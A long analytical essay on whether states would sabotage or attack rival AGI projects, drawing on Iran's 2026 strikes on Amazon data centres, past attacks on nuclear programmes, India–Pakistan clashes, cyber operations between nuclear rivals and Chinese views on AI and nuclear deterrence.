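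An American attack on China would also be extremely difficult, but the United States has long-range bombers, submarines and bases in Asia, and would have less to destroy. The simulation starts from an estimate that China has about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power and assumes that tighter chip controls will reduce this to 9 per cent. If China attacked first and the United States retaliated in kind, China could end up further behind than before.

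China, the state usually expected to attack, is therefore less able than the United States to do so with conventional weapons. It can spy, hack and hire saboteurs, but it may have few options between those measures and a nuclear attack on the American mainland. This is a problem for the idea of a sabotage ladder, in which a state escalates one step at a time, because China might have to either stop at the early steps or make a very dangerous jump.

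Taiwan is the main exception. Its chip factories are well within range of China's conventional missiles, so China could attack American AI without hitting American soil. But such an attack would work best when there is least evidence to justify it, and it would probably start a war over Taiwan.

### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The only observed air attacks on large data centres are Iran's strikes on Amazon's, which began on 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel started bombing Iran in February. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another exploded near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of Amazon's size.

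Amazon groups its data centres into "availability zones", which are meant to fail separately so customers can keep working if one goes down. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. The outages affected banks, payment services and delivery apps across the region.

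Iran's Revolutionary Guards later threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple, and a day after that Iran hit an Amazon site in Bahrain again, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. In July the Guards claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site there. BTW Media notes that neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials confirmed this, and that Amazon's Bahrain service was already down.

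Recovery has been slow. At the end of April, Amazon told customers in Bahrain to restore their work from backups in other regions and said repairs would take several months. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, it announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage in Bahrain covered several zones, more than Amazon had designed its services to withstand. The company was replacing equipment but gave no date for restoring full service.

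By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. An AI developer with copies of its models elsewhere could similarly resume work if it found enough spare chips. Amazon's wider business hardly depended on the lost sites, and the company still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

The UAE had more to lose because it was building one of the largest AI projects outside the United States, planned as a single 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the first phase, Stargate UAE, with a map purportedly showing the site. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), officials now want to spread most of the project across the country. They are considering underground sites, with the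 most sensitive data perhaps inside mountains, as well as interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. The first phase will probably go ahead with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that OpenAI, which was expected to use a fifth of the campus, had not signed a lease by mid-September.

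The case is good evidence that drones can put a large commercial data centre out of action for months, and that a government will consider dispersal and hardening afterwards, but it is weak evidence about an attack on a nuclear power. Iran was already at war, neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and both are close to Iran. The sites provided ordinary cloud services, and there is no public sign that their loss delayed a frontier model. The length of the outage may also be a poor guide to how quickly a country could recover from a single attack, because Amazon was trying to rebuild while Iran continued to threaten the sites.

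## The historical record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are a closer precedent for attacks on AGI projects than Iran's wartime strikes on Amazon, because governments at peace have had to decide whether to stop a rival before it became more dangerous. They have usually considered an attack but decided against it.

### Who attacks and who only considers it

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In its statistical tests, states were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had a history of violent conflict with the country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policies diverged. Fear of military retaliation did not deter states, and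 concern about international condemnation made no apparent difference.

In 2020 another team reran the analysis of past conflict with the original data and code and got the same coefficient, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, according to FORRT's entry on *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. This confirms the arithmetic but adds no new cases. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so past conflict clearly matters, but the data cannot show how much. Sobek, Foster and Robison looked at armed conflict in general and found a compatible pattern, in which rivals have reason to settle their grievances by force before a weapons programme is complete.

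Attacks on nuclear programmes have been rare. There were 16 between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars already under way. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two in peacetime, both by Israel.

Every target in the data lacked nuclear weapons, so the finding about retaliation covers only conventional retaliation and is less alarming for AI than it looks. The study also groups attacks that leaders carried out with plans they seriously considered but dropped, and they may have dropped some of those plans for fear of retaliation. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, gives the expected military toll as one reason the United States did not bomb China or North Korea. Fear of condemnation helped dissuade India from bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s.

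In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press implied, because Iran had never fought a war with Israel or the United States and its nuclear programme was too scattered, and perhaps too well hidden, to destroy. Israel and the United States attacked the programme in June 2025. Iran and Israel had exchanged direct fire in April and October 2024, so the attack fits the theory that past violence makes such attacks more likely. But the programme was still hard to destroy, and they attacked anyway. King's College London's *Can Israel destroy Tehran's nuclear programme* suggests that Israeli leaders saw a rare opportunity because Iran was weak at home and its regional allies were in retreat. A government may therefore accept poor odds of lasting success if its enemy looks unusually vulnerable.

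### American and Soviet restraint

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, so it is the best precedent for a state with a monopoly on AGI. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, argued in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country could become a threat. President Truman never ordered such an attack.

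The danger did not seem close, because in July 1949 the CIA still thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. An attack also looked unpromising. For most of this period the United States had few bombs, knew little about where the Soviet plants were, and could not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe in response. The case is evidence against the idea that a state will readily go to war to preserve a monopoly, although American leaders did not know how little time they had left.

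President Kennedy was more worried about China. American officials considered sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy Chinese nuclear plants, and even attacking them with tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. A State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much. The United States thus held back partly because it judged that a Chinese bomb would be tolerable, and Fearon urges governments worried about AGI to make the same judgement.

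The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, after the two countries fought on their border. China already had a small nuclear arsenal. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two governments opened border talks that autumn. It is unclear whether Moscow was seriously preparing an attack or trying to frighten Beijing into negotiating. If it was a threat, it is an early example of the kind of coercion that MAIM relies on, but it produced border talks and did not stop China's nuclear programme.

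### Iraq and Syria

Israel feared that Iraq would use Osirak, a research reactor supplied by France, to make plutonium for bombs. Iranian aircraft bombed it in September 1980 but caused only minor damage. Israel destroyed it in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built three, four or five bombs and that Israel would have been lost.

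France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid, and Iraq never replaced the reactor. But research published by Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the attack led Iraq to make a more determined effort to build nuclear weapons, and that such attacks can drive a programme underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security. Iraq began enriching uranium in secret. During the Gulf War of 1991, the United States failed to bomb some of the facilities because it did not know they existed.

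*The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, says that neither Iraq nor Syria successfully restarted its programme after an Israeli attack. This is true of their reactors but misleading about Iraq, whose secret programme grew for most of a decade after Israel's raid on its reactor. Defenders of the raid can point out that Iraq still had no bomb by 1991. Critics answer that the reactor was under international inspection, so using it to make a bomb in secret would have been difficult. The dispute depends on what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can know. The better-supported conclusion is that the raid closed one route to a bomb and encouraged Iraq to take another that was harder to detect.

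The attack on Syria was more clearly successful. In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the US Air Force could easily destroy it but expected a severe backlash against bombing a sovereign country without warning. Israel attacked alone that September, and few leaders condemned it. American officials estimated that a replacement would take three to six years to build. Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have started again.

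The Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes each depended on one main site and foreign help, and neither was close to producing a bomb. Attacks have generally delayed nuclear programmes most when they came long before the danger was imminent. That is also when the attacker has the weakest legal case and the least evidence of a threat. An attack on Taiwan's chip factories would involve the same trade-off.

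### Iran

Stuxnet, a computer program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, infected the control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while operators saw normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, but its stock of enriched uranium continued to grow. Security researchers discovered the program in June 2010, which allowed Iran to remove it. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years.

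Killing scientists might do more lasting harm. Researchers at Georgia Tech found that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. Attackers killed ten scientists from Iran's programme between 2007 and the start of Israel's campaign in June 2025.

By June 2025, Iran could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within a week, according to *Why the United States Acted Now Against Iran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Iran's supreme leader had probably not decided to build one. But negotiations had stalled, and the American government feared that its opportunity to stop Iran was disappearing. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States then bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

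*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reported that early intelligence assessments suggested the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only months, although President Trump said they had obliterated it. American intelligence agencies estimated before the strikes that Iran needed three to six months to build a bomb, and afterwards that it needed nine months to a year, according to Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*. The attack therefore added roughly six months.

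The estimate was the same in May 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun a second, much larger war against Iran in February. American forces concentrated on conventional military targets because the 2025 strikes had left few valuable nuclear sites to bomb, according to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

These estimates measure how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so the actual delay could be much longer if Iran never decides to. They may also understate the damage. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, argues that the killing of scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. But Iran may still have about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*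 (2026) reports that most of this uranium is in cylinders the size of scuba tanks, which Iran could move without large vehicles.

The attacks also left outsiders knowing less about the programme. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

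Governments deciding whether to attack again now have less information than they had before the first attack, and the targets are better protected. In September 2026 Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* reported that the Pentagon was hurrying to test bombs that might penetrate deeper than those it dropped in 2025. Trump was hinting at strikes on Pickaxe Mountain by early November, according to ABC News' *Tehran's 'finger on the trigger,' Ghalibaf says amid negotiations* (2026). After a first attack on AI projects, states could similarly lose the visibility that MAIM depends on.

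Bombing also hasn't made Iran noticeably more willing to compromise. American intelligence analysts judged in July 2026 that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften its negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). This weakens the hope that sabotage would persuade a much stronger country to negotiate limits on AI. Even without nuclear weapons, Iran was able to do serious harm to its attackers and everyone else by severely restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for about a fifth of the world's oil.

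### Targets that already had nuclear weapons

Iran had most of what it needed for a bomb but could not threaten to use one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that this position failed to deter Israel and the United States, and that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its nuclear capability grew. The United States and China, by contrast, can threaten nuclear retaliation.

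Fuhrmann lists four cases in which someone proposed, planned or carried out an attack on nuclear facilities in a country that already had nuclear weapons.

| Target | Would-be attacker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1950s | Some influential Americans favoured it | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | No attack |
| Israel, 1981 | Libya, in reply to the Osirak raid | Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping |
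| Israel, 1991 | Iraq | Missiles aimed at the Dimona reactor missed |

Only Iraq attacked, and it was already under heavy bombardment from an American-led coalition. The record therefore suggests that an open attack on a nuclear power's AI projects is unlikely. It is less reassuring about a state that expects to lose its own deterrent, because no government in these cases had to choose between attacking a nuclear power and waiting to be disarmed. The Soviet Union could tolerate China's small arsenal in 1969 because its own was far larger and China could not have disarmed it.

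There is less evidence about whether having a nuclear-armed ally deters such attacks. None of the countries whose programmes were bombed had a nuclear-armed ally committed to defending it. The United States held back from attacking North Korea in 1994, when North Korea had a defence treaty with China, but the treaty may not have been the reason. North Korean artillery could have hit Seoul, and a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis. William Perry, then secretary of defence, later said that the United States had been prepared to risk a war.

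In most peacetime cases, the country considering an attack already had nuclear weapons and wanted to stop another from getting them. This looks more like an AGI leader protecting a monopoly than a state that is behind and afraid. Egypt's plan to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor during the 1967 crisis is closer to the case of a fearful state that is behind, but Egypt never carried it out. When the Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, they also feared that Germany might get the bomb first. A British commando raid failed in 1942, bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany in 1944. But the Allies were already at war, so the attacks added little to the risks they faced.

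### India and Pakistan agree not to attack

Indian leaders considered destroying Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta several times in the 1980s, in a joint operation with Israel. Indira Gandhi approved a plan but called off the raid at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in 1984. Each country therefore risked losing its own facilities if it attacked first.

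On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. It covers power and research reactors, plants that make fuel, enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and stores of radioactive material. Since 1992 the two governments have exchanged lists of these sites and their locations each January. They continued to do so after their 1999 war in the Kargil district of Kashmir.

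The agreement required little trust between the two countries, because it does not limit their nuclear programmes or provide for inspections, and each government decides which sites to declare. It did not stop either country from building weapons, and both tested bombs in 1998. It did, however, give them a clear line between an ordinary war and an attack on nuclear facilities, at a time when a mistaken fear of such an attack could have been very dangerous.

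The United States and China could exchange lists of data centres and promise not to attack them, which would be almost the reverse of MAIM. The promise would reduce the danger of a mistaken attack, but not the fear that a rival's AI might eventually disarm its opponent. India and Pakistan could accept each other's progress because each expected to have a deterrent of its own. An AI agreement would be more durable if both sides were similarly confident that their nuclear forces would survive.

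### Where the comparison with AI fails

Civilian ownership has not protected nuclear facilities from attack, so it may not protect data centres either. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished Bushehr nuclear power station, which was being built with West German help. Osirak and the three Iranian sites that the United States bombed in 2025 were all under international inspection. The more important difference is that bombing a mixed-use data centre might cut off banks and other businesses abroad, which bombing a nuclear plant does not do.

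AI is also more dispersed. Israel had to destroy only one building complex in Iraq and one in Syria, but a national AI industry has dozens of sites. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that AI projects are probably visible and easy to sabotage now but may not stay that way. Iran had to hide its uranium after the bombing, whereas an AI developer can copy a trained model abroad before an attack.

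Commercial incentives make AGI projects harder to delay than nuclear programmes. A government can leave a nuclear weapons programme unfinished for years, as Iran did, but AI companies keep improving their models to attract customers. An attack on one company would not remove that incentive for it or its competitors. The Osirak raid also made France unwilling to supply Iraq, but foreign chipmakers would be unlikely to abandon American AI companies after an attack because much of their income comes from those companies.

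Finally, nuclear programmes have thresholds that are easier to recognise than those of AI projects. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and measure its purity, and a test explosion proves that a country can build a bomb. China's test in October 1964 ended the American debate about preventing a Chinese bomb. A government would have no comparable event to show that a rival's AI could now threaten its nuclear forces. The government might attack a project that was years from that point, or keep planning an attack after the rival already had the capability it feared.

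## Sabotage below the nuclear threshold between nuclear-armed states

Nuclear powers hack, raid and occasionally bombard one another, but no state at peace has bombed a nuclear power's nuclear facilities. A state that wanted to hold back a rival's AI would probably start with covert sabotage, which looks cheap and unlikely to bring nuclear retaliation. The usual argument that such sabotage is safe is the stability-instability paradox, the idea that smaller attacks become safer when each side deters the other from nuclear war.

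### Two readings of the paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the stability-instability paradox its best-known form in 1965, when he wrote that the more stable the nuclear balance, the less stable the peace at lower levels of violence. Michael Krepon notes in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) that Snyder also wrote that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Robert Jervis restated the paradox in more general terms in 1984, but Bailo and Goldsmith point out in *No paradox here?* (2021) that he thought an attacker could not be sure of keeping a small war under control.

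Secure nuclear arsenals may make smaller attacks safer to carry out. China could then hack an American laboratory, believing that Washington would not risk its cities over a ruined training run. But if fear of escalation also deters small attacks, China would hesitate to hack the laboratory.

In an unpublished draft, Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, turn the first reading into a model. Two states dispute something worth 1. Either can start a conventional war, and then each decides whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The war stays conventional only if both prefer it to striking first, which for each state means

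p − c > b − n(1 − b)

Here p is the state's chance of winning the conventional war, c is the loss from fighting it, b is the state's chance of winning a nuclear war by striking first, and n is what the state loses if that strike fails.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a conventional war, which brings losses of 0.1, while a failed first strike brings losses of 10. Limited war is then possible as long as neither side's first strike has more than about a 95 per cent chance of working. If a failed strike brings losses of 100, the limit rises above 99 per cent. Beyond the limit, both sides expect any conventional war to turn nuclear, so neither starts one. On these figures, a rival could get a long way towards being able to disarm the other side before small attacks became much more dangerous, but the danger would then rise abruptly.

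### Statistics on pairs of nuclear states

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found support for the stability-instability paradox. War was far less likely between two nuclear-armed states, but they took more risks in lesser disputes. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used different methods and found that such pairs were neither significantly less likely to fight wars nor significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict.

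Much depends on which pairs of states are compared. Bailo and Goldsmith count 13,813 pairs of states without nuclear weapons, and many of them, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have no reason to fight. Almost any pair of great powers seems prone to conflict by comparison. Of the 44 nuclear pairs, 25 had no military disputes between 1954 and 2010.

Kroenig and Trager avoid this problem by comparing nuclear pairs only with one another, from 1950 to 1992. Pairs in which each state could deliver nuclear weapons to the other's territory had a military dispute in 10 per cent of years, compared with 4 per cent for the other pairs. That fits the paradox, but the data contain just 46 disputes, and some were only threats or shows of force. Being able to reach an enemy's territory is also weak evidence of a secure second strike, because the weapons might not survive an attack.

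Bailo and Goldsmith compare each nuclear pair with an artificial twin built from non-nuclear rivals with a similar history of conflict. The twin for India and Pakistan is 57 per cent Egypt and Israel and 32 per cent Greece and Turkey, with two Latin American pairs making up the rest. After 1990, when Bailo and Goldsmith treat both countries as nuclear powers, India and Pakistan fought much more than their twin. China and India did not, nor did North Korea and the United States, although the North Korean comparison rests on only four years of data. One case in three is thin support for the theory, especially since India and Pakistan are one of the two pairs that made it popular.

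Even that case may not fit the paradox. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) argues that Pakistan attacked because the danger of nuclear escalation was real. If the danger had been negligible, India could have used its stronger army freely, and Pakistan would have had more reason not to attack. Kapur concludes that, up to a point, nuclear instability encourages limited attacks by the weaker side, which is the reverse of what the paradox predicts.

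### Fighting between India and Pakistan

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani soldiers crossed the de facto border in Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil that overlooked an important Indian road. Pakistan said they were Kashmiri militants. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), an account by a former Indian diplomat, describes how Indian intelligence intercepted a call between Pakistani generals in late May that revealed the operation. India sent its air force against the intruders but ordered it not to cross the de facto border. More than a thousand people died before the fighting ended in July.

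In 2016, Indian special forces raided militant bases across the Line of Control in Kashmir, and India announced the raid the next morning. Pakistan avoided public pressure to retaliate by insisting that no raid had taken place, although two of its soldiers had died that night.

Denial was impossible during the February 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. After a suicide bombing killed at least 40 Indian paramilitaries, Indian aircraft bombed a camp at Balakot, outside disputed Kashmir. Pakistani jets crossed into Indian-held Kashmir the next day, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, says Indian officials told him that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. He says Pakistan's army chief told another American official that India had moved first. According to Pompeo, the Americans took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not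 preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration but considers the American role critical.

The fighting of May 2025 went further. After terrorists killed 26 people in Kashmir, India hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-held Kashmir, avoided military targets and told Pakistan that the operation was over. Pakistan retaliated anyway. By the fourth day it was firing short-range ballistic missiles, and India was hitting airfields across the country. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) puts the dead at fewer than 200. Both governments tried to calibrate their attacks, but each was sometimes surprised by the other's choices and probably mistook a reply that was meant to be proportionate for an escalation. American diplomacy again helped to end the fighting, but in a crisis between the United States and China, Washington would be a combatant and could not mediate.

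These clashes are good evidence that nuclear powers can exchange limited attacks and stop. But India could bomb a camp and declare success whether or not the camp mattered much, while a state that feared a rival's superintelligence would need to stop the project. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that limited conventional coercion between nuclear powers should rarely work, because the attacker has to hold back, which makes it harder to win.

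### Hacking between nuclear rivals

Cyber operations have caused less trouble than air strikes. In June 2019 the United States revealed that it had planted malware in Russia's electricity grids as a deterrent, according to the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019). The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon gained lasting access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems. CSIS's *Red Kraken* (2026) reports the assessment that China was preparing to disrupt these systems in a crisis.

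Neither operation led to fighting, but both were meant to get into position to do damage, and neither is known to have done much. They show that nuclear rivals will tolerate hostile code in their infrastructure. That is reassuring about spying on an AI laboratory, but it is little evidence of how a rival would respond to the wrecking of one. The damage from sabotage might also be too brief to matter. In a CSIS exercise in July 2026, an AI agent playing Beijing used cyberattacks to disrupt ports on the American West Coast for three to five days. A disruption that short could be valuable in a war over Taiwan, but it would hardly affect an AI project.

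Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, attributes the lack of escalation partly to secrecy, which gives governments time to cool down. States are also reluctant to attack through network access that gives them good intelligence, because they may lose that access. *Deescalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology* adds that people in simulated crises have more often chosen cyber options to calm a conflict than to widen it. But cyberattacks have also been weak so far. If AI agents make them much more powerful, as Sulmeyer expects, past restraint will be a poorer guide to how states will respond.

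Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) tested whether almost 1,100 Americans would treat a cyberattack as less serious than a bomb that did the same harm. Their nine scenarios of an attack on an American power plant combined three means (cyber, conventional and nuclear) with three kinds of harm (economic damage, deaths and nuclear fallout) (Schneider 2018). When the attack killed thousands, 42 per cent supported air strikes in reply to a cyberattack, compared with 55 per cent for a conventional attack and 62 per cent for a nuclear one, according to the pair's account in Good Authority. Support for air strikes was therefore lower after a cyberattack, but still substantial.

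In other experiments, the harm matters more. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes a survey by Leal and Musgrave in which deaths produced the harshest demands for retaliation, but economic damage in the billions of dollars also produced severe ones. This is relevant to AI because sabotage of a large data centre could cost billions without killing anyone. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that covertness matters more than either the means or the harm, because support for retaliation depends on how sure people are of who did it and how soon they find out.

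One American survey followed a real attack by a nuclear rival, the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies reached American government networks through a software supplier. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that only 25 per cent of men and 13 per cent of women wanted a physical attack on Russia. All these surveys asked ordinary citizens, who would not make the decision. Kreps and Schneider mention crisis games in which American decision-makers were more likely to ignore a cyberattack than to answer it with force. A president who believed that the country's future depended on one laboratory might be more willing to use force.

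### When the saboteur doubts its own deterrent

The stability-instability paradox assumes that both sides have a secure second strike, but a state that fears a rival's AI doubts its own. Usually it doubts its future deterrent more than its present one. While it can still retaliate, it can sabotage the rival's project with a fairly low risk of nuclear war. If the rival may already be able to disarm it, theories differ on what would happen. Kroenig and Trager's model implies that neither side would dare to start even a limited fight, while Kapur's argument suggests that the weaker side might use the danger of escalation to deter retaliation.

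Neither theory applies well to a state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent. In the model, a state that holds back keeps what it has, but a state that expects to be disarmed could lose everything by waiting. Pakistan's nuclear weapons protected it because India could not count on destroying them. A rival that believed it could destroy them all would have much less to fear from escalation.

Deniability would help a saboteur less than it seems. Few states could sabotage a frontier laboratory, so Washington would suspect China almost regardless of the evidence. In an experiment with 2,025 Americans, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* found that doubt about the culprit reduced support for retaliation, but that people gave rivals the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. Russia could exploit this by damaging an American project and letting China take the blame. Ambiguity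 also helps a victim that wants to avoid a fight. Pakistan denied India's 2016 raid, and an American government could similarly keep the peace by accepting a company's story that a bug had ruined its training run.

Repeating small attacks also raises the overall chance of both success and escalation. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of causing a useful delay and a 1 per cent chance of starting a serious military confrontation. Ten attempts would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success and nearly a 10 per cent chance of a confrontation. But the developer would learn from each attempt. If the chance of success halved every time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be only 19 per cent, while the risk of a confrontation would stay the same.

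A saboteur in that position would be tempted to escalate. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) defines stability as negative feedback, in which pushing a system one way creates forces that push it back. Failed sabotage could create positive feedback instead, since better defences would drive a desperate attacker to more severe sabotage.

### Sabotage mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces

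Lonergan identifies narrow conditions under which a cyber operation could cause unintended escalation, above all when it threatens nuclear command and control. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls the underlying problem entanglement. Nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, radars and communications, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Hersman (2020) warns that conventional and nuclear warning and delivery systems are becoming less separate.

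AI could further entangle civilian and military systems. A power station that supplies an AI laboratory may also supply a military base, and a cloud company that trains frontier models may also run software for the armed forces. The intent behind a cyber intrusion is also hard to judge, because a hacker who can spy on a network can often disable it.

How a government interprets such an intrusion depends on what it already believes. Suppose it finds hostile code in a network that serves both an AI laboratory and its early-warning radars, and thinks a rival planning a disarming strike would plant such code 90 per cent of the time, while a rival with no such plan would do so 10 per cent of the time. If it had put the chance of a planned strike at 1 per cent before the discovery, it should now put it at about 8 per cent. If it had put the chance at 10 per cent, because it thought AI was making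 such strikes possible, it should now put it at 50 per cent.

Retaliation for sabotage may be more dangerous than the sabotage itself. The first victim would probably be the leader in AI, with little fear for its own deterrent, but its retaliation would target a state already afraid of losing one. If the United States responded to Chinese sabotage by breaking into Chinese networks, Beijing would see the kind of intrusion it might expect before a disarming strike, from the country it already suspected of planning one. The events of 2019 show how quickly such suspicions can arise even when neither side has attacked the other's nuclear forces.

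All this remains hypothetical. *The Link between Cyberspace and Conflict* expects escalation mainly when hacking seems to affect a state's ability to fight, but it acknowledges that its scenarios have not yet happened and urges caution about them. A declared policy of sabotage might even make some intrusions less alarming. If the rival would plant such code half the time only to slow AI research, the government that started at 10 per cent should end at only 17 per cent. But real preparations for a disarming strike would then be easier to overlook.

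### Whether mutual sabotage would break the paradox

Under the stability-instability paradox, nuclear weapons deter nuclear war and so leave room for smaller attacks. As long as both arsenals are secure, covert sabotage of AI projects is the kind of conflict to expect, and MAIM depends on there being room for it. Some opponents of MAIM claim that it would break the paradox, because sabotage is too weak and uncertain a punishment to stop anyone from taking risks, but the paradox does not depend on small attacks deterring anything.

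The paradox would stop protecting the saboteur if AI made a disarming strike look feasible, or if either side believed sabotage was the start of one. This is a problem for MAIM, because a state that sabotages a rival to save its nuclear deterrent has the strongest motive when that deterrent is about to fail, which is also when sabotage is most likely to lead to nuclear war. Acting years earlier would be safer, but the state would have to rely on a forecast that might be wrong. A state that fears only economic or political domination does not face this dilemma, because its deterrent stays secure. It can keep up low-level sabotage for years, much as nuclear rivals already hack one another.

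## Chinese writing on AI as a threat to the nuclear deterrent

Most writers on preventive attack cast China as the saboteur. Chinese strategists do write about AI as a danger to their nuclear deterrent, but they mostly mean better sensors, drones and hacking tools, and they usually propose strengthening China's own forces in response.

### A fear older than AI

Tong Zhao's study of Chinese nuclear policy for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes China's decades-long effort to build a credible second-strike force. The force does not have to match the American one. According to CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), Chinese authors describe the relationship with the United States as "asymmetric strategic stability". The two sides are unequal, but neither can prevent the other from retaliating, so neither has much reason to strike first.

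A country that relies on a few nuclear weapons surviving a first strike will worry about anything that helps an enemy find or intercept them. Zhang Yan, a scholar at the Chinese military's National Defense University, warned in 2018 that conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces. The argument was based on precision guidance and information networks, which improved greatly after the Cold War, and it did not depend on AI.

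Some insiders are more confident. In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, Liu reports a speech by Wang Xiangsui, a former colonel, who said China had built an "underground Great Wall" of tunnels to hide and move its missiles and could now credibly retaliate. Wang had reason to sound confident in public, because a deterrent works only if the enemy believes in it.

### AI that finds submarines and mobile missiles

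Alex Lewis Richter surveyed Chinese articles on AI and nuclear weapons for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, in June 2025. Many of the writers expect AI to help an attacker detect targets, sort data and decide faster. A 2019 paper from the Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing is an early, general version of this argument.

The Chinese writing is most specific about submarines. Cheap underwater drones could wait at the narrow passages that submarines must use to reach their patrol areas, then follow each one or keep it out of certain waters. In December 2024 a scholar at the University of International Relations in Beijing said researchers in China were studying this threat because the country has fewer missile submarines than some other nuclear powers, and they perform worse. Richter counts six Chinese missile submarines and fourteen American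 ones.

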